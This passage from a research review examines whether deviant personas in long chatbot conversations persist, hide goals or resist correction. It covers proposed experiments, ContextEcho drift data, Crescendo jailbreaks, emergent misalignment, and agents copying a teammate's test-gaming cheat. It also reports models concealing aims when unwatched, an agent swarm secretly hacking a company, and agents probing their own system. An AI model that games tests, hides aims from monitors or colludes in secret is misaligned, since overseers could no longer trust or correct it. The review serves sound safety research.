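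These results come from five conversations and two versions of one small model, so they cannot establish how much of the influence usually comes from the user and how much from the model. They also cover only a model that keeps the Assistant's manner throughout. In a Crescendo conversation, the model's replies are mostly information that the user later builds on, and a model can use information just as well when someone else wrote it. A hostile tone might depend more on whether the model wrote the earlier replies itself.

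### An experiment that would decide the matter

None of these studies rewrote a deviant persona's replies to see whether the persona survived. An experiment could take conversations in which a persona had emerged without an instruction to play it, stop each one at turn 20, and prepare three versions of the history. The first would be unchanged. The second would keep the user's messages but rewrite the model's replies in the Assistant's voice, with the same information and length. The third would keep the model's replies but make the user's earlier messages neutral.

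Every version would end with the same ordinary question, such as how to settle a quarrel between friends, and the model would answer it hundreds of times. Judges who did not know which version they were reading would score the answers for hostility or deceit. The views make different predictions:

| View | Model's replies rewritten in the Assistant's voice | User's earlier messages made neutral |
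|---|---|---|
| The conversation is evidence about the speaker | Persona mostly disappears | Persona persists or grows stronger, because its hostility now looks unprovoked |
| The model continues a pattern of examples | Persona mostly disappears | Little change |
| The default is loosely held and the latest message dominates | Little change, since the final question already brings the model back | Little change, for the same reason |
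| Characters wear away unless something renews them | Some weakening | Persona fades, because the user no longer renews it |

The view that Crescendo works by hiding harm predicts that no hostile persona will appear, so it would need a separate test. Researchers could also vary the final question. If an intimate question revived the persona and a practical one did not, even after the model's replies had been rewritten, that would be strong evidence that the persona depends on the latest message.

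The replies would need careful rewriting, because a user message like "please stop insulting me" makes no sense after a polite reply. Some conversations would be unusable or would need small edits to both sides. Replacing every reply with "Acknowledged" would work less well, because a model that has given the same one-word answer twenty times might behave oddly for that reason alone. In a final set of conversations, a live simulated user could continue from the rewritten replies. This would measure how much of the persona returns through the user's reactions.

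Outsiders could run most of this on any commercial model whose API lets them write the earlier assistant messages. The large existing tests have not done so. *ContextEcho*, for example, measured drift in 23 models by giving them a transcript another model had written, and notes that drift from their own replies remains untested.

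## When the change sets in and whether it can be undone

The views also predict different timing. If a deviant character comes from learning from examples, it should build up slowly. If it comes from evidence about who is speaking, it could appear suddenly and be slow to leave. If it comes from a loosely held default, it should come and go with the subject. *ContextEcho*, first published in May 2026 and later extended to newer models, has the most detailed data on when a change begins and what reverses it, though the change it measured was mild.

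### Questioning copies of a coding session

The researchers collected 57 working sessions from 29 volunteers who had used Claude Code or Codex CLI, programs in which a model edits files and runs commands for the user. They compared 23 models on one of these sessions, which had 1,242 turns. It contained 9,643 messages because the model took many steps of its own for each request.

At 12 points in this session, the researchers copied the context, asked a question on the copy and then threw the copy away, so no question could affect a later answer. The main test had five questions, such as which programming language the model liked best and whether it ever got tired of helping with bugs. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 3. A 3 meant the guarded reply typical of an AI assistant, and a 0 meant a plain claim to a personal preference or experience. As a control, the models answered the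 same questions after meaningless filler text with the same length and layout as the session:

drift gap = average score after filler − average score after the real session

Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, averaged 2.23 after filler and 1.40 after the session, a gap of 0.83. The gap was at least 0.30 in 17 of the 23 models. It ranged from −0.15 for Command R7B to 1.00 for Kimi K2.6, which the researchers tested at only one point. Claude Opus 4.1, from the same developer as Haiku, had a gap of −0.05. Newer models vary just as much. In September 2026 tests on other sessions from the collection, the gap was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6 Astra.

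A typical shift was from "I don't have personal preferences" to a firm choice of Python. Answers to "Who are you?" barely changed, and answers to factual questions did not change. The researchers did not test for hostility, and they warn against using the scores to call one model safer than another.

### A shift within 25 messages

The first of the 12 points came 100 messages into the session, and the shift was often already there. To find out when it began, the researchers tested four Anthropic models at earlier points, with five wordings of each question. These are some of the gaps they found:

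| Messages so far | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.08 |
| 25 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.80 | −0.08 |
| 100 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 1.00 | −0.24 |
| 500 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.12 |
| 1,500 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.12 |

Most of these figures are uncertain by about 0.4 either way, so the ups and downs after message 25 mean little. Three of the four models shifted within 25 messages and then stayed roughly level, and the fourth never shifted. Across all 57 sessions, Claude Sonnet 5's gap was slightly smaller in the last third of a session than in the first.

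Most of the tests gave the model only a fixed window of about 30,000 characters from the session, so later copies contained no more text than earlier ones. That alone could keep the curve flat. But when the researchers repeated the test without cutting the text, the gap still changed by only 0.01 from start to end, with a margin of error of about 0.18.

The early onset also helps explain why *ContextEcho* conflicts with Lu and colleagues, who found that models stayed close to the Assistant in coding conversations of up to 15 turns. If the shift takes 25 messages or fewer, the length of the *ContextEcho* sessions cannot account for the difference. A more likely reason is that Lu and colleagues measured activations while the models answered coding requests, whereas *ContextEcho* interrupted the work with personal questions. When *ContextEcho* steered Qwen 3 32B back along the Assistant Axis,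 the model's answers did not become more guarded, so the two measures seem to capture different things.

Shuffled text from the session, or text from an unrelated session, shifted Sonnet 5 about as much as the original text did, to within 0.02 points. It therefore seems unlikely that the character grows out of a specific chain of remarks. The result fits better with learning from examples, since shuffled replies are still examples of a manner. But if the model were learning from examples, the effect should have kept growing as they accumulated.

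The measured size of the shift also depends on the judge. Sonnet 5's average gap ranged from −0.12 to 0.17 across five judge models, although the judges agreed on which models shifted more.

### Compaction and a short reminder

When a session outgrows the context window, coding programs replace the older text with a summary, a step called compaction. This did little to undo the change in the model's manner. Across 169 compactions in the 57 sessions, the gap changed by only −0.03 on average, and in the main session it rose about as often as it fell.

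Compaction may still have a brief effect that the measurements missed. In the main session, the researchers took their next measurement about 100 messages after each compaction. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 had first shifted within 25 messages, so they could have returned to their usual manner after a compaction and shifted again before the next measurement.

A short inserted exchange of about 78 tokens worked much better. A user message reminded the model that it was an AI assistant with no aesthetic preferences, and a scripted reply acknowledged this. A second message asked for commands on a single line and gave an example. Scores rose to near the maximum for nearly all the models measured. Sonnet 4.5 still had a perfect score after 20 more turns about coding, and Sonnet 5's score was still high about 100 messages later. The exchange stayed in the context, unlike the reminders that Leins and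 colleagues gave for one reply at a time, which may partly explain why its effect lasted.

The shift did not become harder to reverse, either. With the reminder exchange in place, Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 averaged 3.00 over all 12 points, so the reminder worked as well after 8,800 messages as after 100. But because the window was fixed, the late reminder shared it with no more text than the early one did.

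It is less clear that the exchange restored anything. The reminder nearly determines the answers, since two of the five questions ask for a favourite language and the most beautiful kind of code. Opus 4.1, which had not drifted, scored only 0.88 after filler but 2.77 with the exchange, so the exchange made its manner more guarded than it had been without any drift.

The researchers also inserted exchanges of the same shape on unrelated matters, as placebos, in ten sessions with Sonnet 5:

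| Inserted text | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.54 |
| Placebo: headings for notes | 1.90 |
| Placebo: unit conversions | 2.00 |
| Placebo: numbered lists | 2.16 |
| The restoring exchange | 2.91 |
| The same instructions given twice, without an example | 2.99 |

The placebos produced between a quarter and nearly half of the full rise. Apparently, any short, orderly exchange moves the model part of the way back, and the reminder's content about the model accounts for the rest. On separate strict formatting tasks, the placebo did about as well as the real exchange. Sonnet 5 passed 82.1% with nothing inserted, 90.2% with the real exchange and 89.4% with the placebo, which was about unit conversions.

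### Conversations that settle into an end state

Change looks more gradual when models talk to each other. In the 20-turn debates that Ko and Geiping published in June 2026, models that debated copies of themselves started out similar in content and style, because they all received the same openings, and gradually moved apart towards their own end states. When some of the debates were repeated, they reached end states similar to those of the first runs. Each end state covers a broad range of replies, and for five of the eight models, replies on different topics were more spread out at the end than at the start.

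To measure how strongly a partner pulls a model, Ko and Geiping compared three points: model A's end state with a copy of itself (a), model B's end state with a copy of itself (b), and A's end state when it debates B (m). They then calculated how far A had moved along the line from a to b:

pull on A = (m − a) · (b − a) / |b − a|²

A pull of 0 means that A made no progress along the line towards B's usual end state, and a pull of 1 means that it went the whole way. The average pull was 0.27 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.67 for GPT-4.1 nano. The two models in a debate usually ended closer together than their separate end states, by 23.6% on average. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano ended 68% closer, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ended slightly further apart. Models also moved a long way in directions unrelated to their partner's end state, so the outcome was not a simple average of their two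 usual end states.

As their opinions settled, the Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to drift towards neutral whichever side they had to defend, though Grok kept its strong support throughout.

Ko and Geiping call the end states attractor-like. In physics, a system returns to an attractor after a small disturbance, but they did not test whether a settled conversation would return to its end state after being disturbed. One could test this by replacing one of the models at turn 20 and continuing the debate. Their results show that an end state depends on the partner as well as the model, which makes it less likely that a model will always end up in one particular character.

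### Statements can change before conduct

A change can look early or gradual depending on what researchers measure. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, had one model try to talk another out of its position on a moral or safety question. They asked the second model for its opinion before and after, and also gave it tasks in which its choice of software tool implied an opinion. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 changed their stated opinions mostly in the first few rounds, but their choices kept changing up to the limit of ten rounds. When the persuader relied on information, GPT-5 changed 72.7% of its stated opinions and 43.3% of its choices by the end.

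The persuader never stopped arguing, so the later changes may have come from the additional arguments rather than from a change that reinforced itself. Even so, the early plateau in *ContextEcho* is based mostly on what models said about themselves, and their behavior could have changed more slowly.

### Recovery after harmful replies

The closest evidence on recovery from bad behaviour comes from *Learning from Mistakes* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 48 master's students to attack Minerva, a small Italian model, and analysed 597 of the conversations. A safety classifier found unsafe replies in 202. In 87 of these, the model returned to safe replies after an average of about two unsafe turns. Safe behaviour then lasted three or four turns on average, and many of the recoveries were temporary.

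The model was not necessarily stuck in the other 115 conversations, because the students generally moved on to a new task once an attack had worked. The average of two turns, however, understates how long unsafe spells last, because it leaves out every spell that lasted until the end. The classifier also agreed with human verdicts on only 77% of conversations. These results suggest that a model can return to safe replies while a user is still attacking it, but they are weak evidence of how often it does.

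Simhi and colleagues describe carryover as a "geometric trap". In the models they studied, the average activations for refusals and for other replies pointed 34 to 67 degrees apart, compared with 6 to 14 degrees for factual errors and correct answers. Carryover tended to be stronger when the angle was wider. But at the rates they measured for one set of risky requests, a model that had stopped refusing would start refusing again after only about three turns on average.

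A return to normal conversation can also be misleading. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* began with a software fault that affected Paul, an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. The software gave the model Paul's description at the start of a session but left it out on later turns. In reconstructions of the fault, one automated status check was enough to cause problems in all ten sessions. In most of them, the agent treated Paul as somebody else. This was no more common after fifteen checks, so here too the change set in early. Restoring the description solved the problem in ten out of ten sessions.

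Arguing with the agent worked less well, and only 13 of 37 affected sessions returned to ordinary conversation after the user contradicted it. In a follow-up, the researcher asked agents that seemed to have recovered who was speaking. Only 1 of 18 answered as Paul, compared with all 17 agents that had kept the description throughout. The hidden identity here was the harmless default, but a deceptive character could be just as hard to notice behind a normal manner.

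### Testing a hostile or deceptive persona

None of these studies supports the idea that a deviant character is permanent within a conversation, but none of them tried to remove a hostile one. A model that says it likes Python can follow a reminder without conflict, whereas a hostile character might reject the same reminder or take it as a provocation.

As in the rewriting experiment, a proper test would need a character that emerged without the model being told to play it. Researchers would copy each conversation at many points, starting with the first few turns, and compare each copy with an ordinary conversation of the same length and subject. Filler text would be a poor control because almost any real conversation differs from it.

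They would then insert the same correction at each point, but give some copies a placebo and others nothing. If the character becomes harder to dislodge, the correction should work less often late in the conversation. If it worked in 90% of copies at turn 5 and 70% at turn 50, detecting the difference reliably would take about 60 copies at each point, ideally from many separate conversations. The late copies would need to include the whole conversation, not just the recent part.

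Each corrected conversation should continue for dozens of turns and then return to the subject that first brought out the character. When Roose changed the subject, Bing gave him shopping advice, and a test that stopped there would have counted the change of subject as a success, even though the character later came back. The scoring should cover what the model does as well as what it says.

Polite answers and an accurate self-description would be weak evidence that a deceptive character had been corrected. Researchers would need to test the model before and after the correction, using tasks where they know the truth and an honest model would act differently from a deceptive one.

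## Whether a deviant character keeps goals and secrets

A deceptive character could pass a test of recovery by behaving well until the test is over. This can happen only if the conversation has produced a character with a hidden aim. It may have produced only a loose set of habits with no aim behind them, such as a sour tone or a readiness to answer harmful requests. Habits should change when whatever prompts them changes, but a character with an aim might go along with a correction and wait for the test to end.

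Few studies have tested whether a deviant persona that emerged over many turns keeps goals and secrets. Most of the evidence comes from characters that experimenters assigned, bad examples they put in the context, or models they retrained.

### What would count as a goal or a secret

Suppose the tenant's suspicious chatbot has acquired the aim of making the tenant rely on nobody else. It should then describe roughly the same aim when researchers ask about it in several wordings, each on a fresh copy of the conversation. Its conduct should also serve the aim on unrelated tasks. If the tenant wants help planning a birthday dinner, for example, it might advise against inviting the flatmate. If it keeps the aim secret, it should do this less when it believes that its developer is reading:

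concealment gap = rate of aim-serving replies when the model believes it is unwatched − rate when it believes it is watched

If the chatbot steered the tenant away from friends in 30% of unwatched replies and 5% of watched ones, the gap would be 25 percentage points. A character that announced its aim to everyone would have a goal but no secret. A secretive character might deny its aim however the question was worded, so researchers would have to rely mainly on its behavior.

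A gap in behavior can have causes other than concealment. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes retrained models that behave well on ordinary questions but badly on questions containing cues from their training data. This can look like hiding even though the model is only reacting to the cue. A notice about monitoring could also simply remind the model to behave. *Tatemae* (2026) has models choose between a safe and an unsafe software tool, with and without such a notice, and acknowledges that a model that chooses safely only under monitoring may be responding to a reminder. A control message that restated the rules without mentioning monitoring would help distinguish this from concealment.

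The model also has to believe the notice. In *Propensities Please* (2026), a model told that nobody would save its conversations often concluded the notice was a trick. A gap of zero could therefore mean that the model assumed someone was watching both times.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, borrow a scale of deception from research on animals. A threatened opossum plays dead by instinct, while a poker player bluffs to change what the opponent believes. To find out which a model resembles, they recommend changing the model's beliefs and checking whether its deception changes too. A chatbot that told the same lie to someone who plainly knew the truth would be more like the opossum.

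### The angel and the demon

In Lu and colleagues' role experiment, a model played a role and was then asked an unrelated harmful question, such as how to run a ransomware attack. The model very rarely gave harmful answers when the role had kept it close to the Assistant. Distance from the Assistant was not the only factor, because the model gave more harmful answers as a demon than as an angel, though both roles were equally distant. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model that leaves the Assistant can take on harmful traits but does not always do so.

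The difference between the angel and the demon shows that a role affects answers on a subject its description did not mention, but not that the demon had a goal of its own. The user had asked for help with a crime, so a character that simply did what it was asked could have given the same answer. A demon with its own goal should also do harm that nobody requested, such as putting a dangerous step into a recipe. The conversations ended after two turns, so they could not show whether a goal would last.

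### Bad advice that spreads to other subjects

The many-shot experiments did not settle whether bad examples can give a model traits that the examples do not contain. In *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, Afonin and colleagues (2025) found that they can. They gave three frontier models examples of bad behaviour in one narrow area, then asked about other topics. With 64 examples, the models gave broadly misaligned replies 2% to 17% of the time, and with 256 the rate reached 58%. The researchers also had the models write out their reasoning step by step. In 67.5% of the misaligned cases, the models justified the harmful reply by adopting a reckless or dangerous persona.

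This is some of the best evidence that a context can produce a general character without retraining. But a model that writes that it is playing a reckless adviser has named a role, which is less than having a goal, and its written reasoning may not be what caused its reply. Afonin and colleagues explain the effect as a conflict between staying safe and following the context, and they found that instructions to prioritize the context made the effect stronger.

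In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of harmful advice about money or extreme sports, either as sample exchanges to continue or as extracts from documents. They then asked it 64 questions, many unrelated to the advice. Gemini gave misaligned replies 30 to 32 percentage points more often after the sample exchanges than after the documents, which produced almost none. In one case, it advised someone who felt isolated after moving abroad to cut off their social support.

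In the test most relevant to conversations, Liu and colleagues placed the harmful advice in earlier turns, as the model's own replies. At most 4.8% of the new replies were misaligned unless a message also asked the model to continue in the same manner. With that request, Gemini's rate rose by about 45 percentage points. If the model had inferred from eight reckless replies that the speaker was reckless, it should not have needed the request. It seems to have treated the replies as a pattern it could follow or ignore.

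Authorship still mattered for one model, Grok 4.1. With the request to continue, it gave misaligned replies up to 35.2% of the time when the advice appeared as its own, but less than 2% when the advice appeared as the output of a software tool. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 showed no effect from the sample exchanges. In Gemini, the financial examples had the strongest effect when there were two to eight of them. The effect weakened in longer contexts as refusals became more common, so a longer run of bad examples does not always produce a stronger character.

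Researchers also disagree about whether a persona explains this effect when it comes from retraining. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that removing a small set of persona directions from a model's activations during retraining cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding the same directions to a model that had received no such retraining raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the effect differs fundamentally from a change of persona. They could predict how badly a retrained model would answer a question from how close the question was to the training data in the original model's activations.

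When retraining makes a model broadly harmful, the model's description of itself may not match its behaviour. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, retrained Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad behaviour. The versions trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice said they resembled a misaligned AI in at least 96% of trials. The versions trained on insecure code or on bad security or legal advice chose the description of an aligned AI every time, though they gave many harmful answers.

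The false self-description may be a side effect of retraining rather than a lie. The researchers found that the activation directions for harmful behaviour and for self-assessment were nearly at right angles, so retraining may have changed one without much changing the other. A false self-description is therefore weak evidence that the character is keeping a secret, unless the description also varies with who is reading.

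### Agents that copy a teammate's cheat

Habits can also pass from one model to another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), AI agents worked on programming problems that each had one faulty test, which correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade writing code to get around a test and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. The rate was 94% among agents who could read a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted, and 4% among those who saw only honest work.

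Vaid then gave agents a second problem with no teammates' work to copy. In one version they continued in the same conversation, and in the other a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes:

| First problem | Cheated on the second problem, same conversation | Cheated on the second problem, fresh agent with notes |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted cheat in view | 70% | 39% |
| No teammates' work in view | 32% | 32% |

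The habit carried over to a new task, as a goal would, but mostly disappeared once the conversation was gone. The experiment does not show which part of the conversation sustained the habit, since the first agent's context contained the teammate's cheat, the label that accepted it and usually a cheat of its own. In another test, all 84 agents copied a cheat presented as a teammate's, but only 72 of 84 copied the same cheat when it was presented as their own earlier attempt. A character continuing its own past conduct should not copy a teammate more readily than itself.

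Permission explains much of the pattern. Agents often mentioned in their written reasoning that the cheat had been accepted. Adding one line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Even with no cheat to copy, 30 of 68 agents cheated after reading that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 who did not read this. Vaid also suggests that the cheats showed agents a method that worked, which would explain why most agents copied even a rejected one.

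None of this requires a character that wants to cheat. The study did not test whether agents cheated less when they thought someone was watching, and it tested the carryover to new problems in only one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Models also differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where an accepted cheat was in view.

AI agents can start cheating without an experimenter's help. Import AI (2026) describes a Google DeepMind simulation in which 100 agents worked on 71 open mathematics problems. One agent found a flaw in the scoring system, and others, though reluctant at first, adopted the trick under competitive pressure until some agents challenged it. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson) describes a case outside the laboratory, in which a swarm of OpenAI agents secretly coordinated to hack another company. This incident shows that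 agents can act in secret, but it doesn't establish that a conversation had given them a new character.

### Where an aim can survive between turns

An ordinary model keeps no notes outside its context, so it may lose an aim that it never writes down. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, tested this with the kind of guessing game that Shanahan and colleagues had imagined. A model secretly chose one of ten numbers or objects and answered yes-or-no questions about it. After every turn, the researchers copied the conversation and, in the copy, asked the model which one it had chosen. Most models changed their choice at least once in every game. GPT-4o changed its number on 43% of turns and its object on 23%, even though its visible answers never contradicted each other. The models kept to a choice only when the researchers wrote it into the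 context.

An aim should be easier to keep than an arbitrary choice, because a model can work out the aim again from the earlier conversation. A context full of resentful remarks about rules would suggest at each turn that the character wants to escape, even if no reply had said so. But a person reading the conversation could infer this too, so the aim would not be much of a secret.

Recent models can pursue a written goal for a long time. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told agents to maximise profit from a simulated share portfolio, then sent them messages urging them to reduce emissions instead. Over 30 steps, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini kept to its original goal almost perfectly. When newer models took over a session in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, several continued its drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to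 the original goal.

These models did not always inherit a goal. In a related test, most of them worked out that they should now maximise profit and invested new money accordingly, but they failed to sell the environmental shares that GPT-4o-mini had left them. An agent that had adopted the environmental aim should have put the new money into environmental shares too. Keeping the old shares looks more like inertia, though someone who saw only the final portfolio could easily mistake it for a hidden purpose.

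*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) offers stronger evidence that agents can acquire a goal. The researchers gave one agent a cause and a drive to spread it, then let it message five others working on a coding project. They counted an agent as converted only if its own memory file clearly promoted the cause. Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 were among the models that took up "AI supremacy", the idea that AI systems should dominate humans, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did not. In one run, agents stopped their assigned work and began probing the system they ran on.

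These agents changed what they did as well as what they said. In another set-up, a cause could survive the wiping of an agent's context because agents had written it into files. But Papadopoulos and colleagues had used an automated search to find messages that spread well, and harmful causes generally spread less than harmless ones, such as whale welfare. The agents also promoted their cause openly, so the study is better evidence that agents can acquire goals than that they can keep secrets.

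Writing an aim down makes it harder to hide. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models a secret word and had them write a story without hinting at it. The word never appeared, but it often shaped the story. One model with the secret "violin" described a slender stringed instrument. A second model, given two stories and one of the secret words, picked the matching story up to 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the instructions told models to avoid every association with the word, most wrote stories so unlike it that the second model picked the wrong story more often than chance. One model with the secret "patience" wrote about a man who throws a plate and speeds off in his car.

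Short jokes did not reveal the secret word, partly because several models told the same stock joke whatever the word was. A hidden aim might likewise not show in brief, routine answers. A harmless word is also a much simpler secret than a plan, so these results do not show how well a model could hide a plan.

### Talking about deceiving and deceiving

Sydney wrote that it wanted to be free and powerful, and it offered Roose a secret that he already knew. This is poor evidence that it was good at deception. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had models play 800 fictional characters and scored how well they matched each character's traits. The average score fell from 3.21 for moral heroes to 2.62 for villains. Models played deceitful and manipulative characters especially badly, often making them crudely aggressive instead. A model that has slipped into a villain's role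 may therefore sound more dangerous than it is, though the test used short fictional scenes with no real user to deceive.

Games with hidden roles give models someone to deceive. In one round of *The Secret Agenda* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7, when asked directly, said it was "aligned with the Liars", while other models lied about their team. *Triadic Werewolf* (2026) found that each model tended to deceive in its own way whatever its role. DeepSeek-V3.1 mostly made things up, whereas GPT-4.1 distorted the truth and never invented anything. This consistency suggests that the models deceived out of habit, even though their lies served a purpose in the game. A model that was working out what its opponents would believe should have varied its methods more with its role.

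The evidence from longer exchanges is mixed. *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks* (2025) told models to deceive and then asked a follow-up question. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 largely stopped deceiving after the first answer. When models did deceive again, up to 87.61% of the new answers were consistent with the original lie. However, one follow-up question is a very short test of whether a model can keep a secret, and the instruction to deceive came from the user. In the simulated workplace of *LH-Deception* (2025), models with longer interactions deceived their supervisor more often. But their interactions were longer because they needed more attempts at each task, so they also had more failures to cover up.

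Even a model that lies consistently may be role-playing. Smith and colleagues describe a test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro plays a guard who conceals a security breach from the President. Gemini gave the false answer but added stage directions about its posture and steady voice, as if writing fiction. Across the set of tests that includes this one, telling a model that it could stop role-playing almost always made it stop.

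The same sentence could be a first test of a deviant persona that emerged over a long conversation, but a persona that persisted after it would not necessarily be lying. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival company's model, they had great difficulty getting Gemini to say otherwise. They think the instruction had changed what the model believed about itself, in which case its false answers were honest mistakes.

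## Ending or shortening conversations

Clearing the context removes whatever a conversation has added to a chatbot's character. The model has no other memory of the exchange, so a hostile tone, a hidden aim and a string of bad examples all disappear, and the developer doesn't need to know which was present. A turn cap, a fixed limit on the number of turns before a conversation must restart, clears the context for every user without a detector or new training.

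### Microsoft's caps on Bing

In its post on Bing's first week, Microsoft said it was considering a tool that would let users clear the context when they chose. On 17 February 2023, three days after Roose's session, it limited testers to 5 turns per session and 50 per day. Once a session reached its limit, the chatbot would not answer again until the user clicked an icon to start a new chat, according to gHacks' *Microsoft pumps Bing Chat sessions to 8 turns*.

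Microsoft cited the confusion it had seen in long sessions, and also pointed out that the "vast majority" of testers found their answers within 5 turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. These figures suggest few people would reach the cap, but they do not show that trouble starts after the fifth turn. Microsoft had said it started at 15 or more questions. A five-turn cap would have stopped Roose before he mentioned the shadow self, though he could have started a new session by mentioning it. The daily limit is harder to explain as a safeguard, because every new session began with an empty context.

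Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* reported a backlash against the cap on social media. Four days after imposing it, Microsoft acknowledged in *The new Bing and Edge* that many testers wanted longer chats back, partly so they could search more effectively. It raised the limits slightly and promised to raise them further. It also attributed the original cap to "a handful of cases" that internal testing would not normally have found.

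| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 |
| 4 March | 8 | 100 |
| A few days later | 10 | 120 |
| 14 March | 15 | 150 |
| Later | 30 | 300 |

The March figures come from trade sites that followed Microsoft executives' posts on Twitter, including Neowin's *Bing Chat now has eight turns for each session* (2023) and Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Sidebar In Stable Edge Browser & Bing Chat Limits Increase* (2023). The last row is from Microsoft's *Bing Preview Release Notes*. Within 25 days, the cap was back at the length at which Microsoft had said problems began, and it later doubled. When the limit reached 10, Neowin inferred in *Bing Chat increases individual chat turns sessions from 8 to 10* that the developers no longer expected longer sessions to bring back the strange replies.

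If that was right, the cap may not have been the reason. Over the same weeks, Microsoft added a choice of tones and changed behaviours that had made some replies seem "defensive or adversarial". It also put a turn counter under each reply, because users found it hard to tell when they would have to start again. In April, Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) called the problem "conversational drift" and listed the cap as its remedy, but gave no figures on how well it worked. It also described an automated system that simulated conversations with Bing and labelled them for harmful content, so Microsoft could probably have compared different caps.

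### The same cap under five views

If a conversation only provides evidence about which character is speaking, capping its length should not reduce the total number of hostile replies a user can expect. In the earlier example, a deviant character with a starting weight of 1% is hostile in 10% of its replies, and the Assistant is hostile in 0.1%. A user who takes 100 turns will get about 0.2 hostile replies on average, whether in one conversation or in twenty conversations of five turns. The single long conversation carries a 1% chance of meeting the deviant character, which then produces about ten hostile replies. With twenty short conversations, the chance of meeting it at least once rises to 18%, but each meeting produces only half a hostile reply on average. To reduce the total, a cap has to interrupt something else that favours the deviant character, such as a series of questions like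 Roose's.

If the model is learning from examples, a cap on turns limits how many bad replies it can learn from. A five-turn session can contain at most four bad replies before its last reply, which in the first illustration of the power law gives that reply a 0.7% chance of being bad too. A 15-turn cap allows 14 bad replies and a chance of about 7%, and a 30-turn cap allows 29 and about 16%. Most of Claude 2.0's replies were insulting after only about eight insulting examples, so on this view even ten turns might be too many for some behaviours.

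A cap on conversation length helps less if the default character is loosely held and the latest message mostly determines the model's position. The new session starts near the Assistant, but an intimate opening message can move the model away again at once. In the pilot with emotional conversations, Gemma's feature for speaking as a character was strongly active from the first reply. A restart could still help where the user and the model reinforce each other. Qwen's user, for example, would have had to start again without the phrase about pattern matching, unless they repeated it in the new session.

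A cap on conversation length looks most useful if long conversations weaken characters, because restarting returns the system prompt to its full share of the context. In that case, the cap protects the developer's instructions, but a deviant persona would have faded without it unless something renewed the persona.

Crescendo conversations are often too short for a cap to stop. The successful ones that Ozmen and Majumdar generated averaged 3.3 turns, which is within Microsoft's strictest limit. A cap would stop only the slower attempts, and a restart lets the user try again with a model that has no record of the first attempt.

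### Single messages, early shifts and long tasks

A turn cap limits the number of messages but not their length, and today's context windows can hold hundreds of example exchanges in one message. When Bullwinkel and colleagues put nearly the whole of each Crescendo conversation into a single user message, the model still gave a harmful reply in four of five cases. Users with no bad intentions can also get around a cap by pasting the old conversation into a new one to continue their work. A limit on message length would prevent this, but it would also keep people from getting help with long documents.

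Some changes appear before any practical cap would take effect. *ContextEcho* tested four models at early points, and three had shifted within 25 messages. Its main session averaged nearly eight messages per turn, so 25 messages would be only about three turns. In the argument over *Avatar 2*, Bing's chatbot turned hostile over one factual disagreement, without a long build-up.

Restarting a conversation could make some models less safe. In Sheoran and Hao's test with medical advice, Claude Sonnet 4.5 became safer with each turn, and clearing the context would have erased the history that apparently made it more cautious. GPT-4.1-mini became less safe over the conversation, but most of its replies were already unsafe by the second turn, so a five-turn cap would have come too late.

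Turn caps are a poor fit for agents. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes models that work on their own for hours, days or weeks. A single request can set off thousands of steps, so a limit on turns would never apply, and a limit on steps would stop the work before it was finished. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, much as the erosion view would predict. It then trained a model to remember them, which kept the model aligned through longer runs, and added a monitor that can pause a session. Compaction shortens an agent's context, but in *ContextEcho* it did little to undo the change in manner.

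### Reminders to take a break

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, published on 4 August 2025, OpenAI announced a milder interruption, reminders that would appear during long sessions. The sample message tells users they have been chatting for a while and asks whether this is a good time for a break, with two buttons, one of which reads "Keep chatting".

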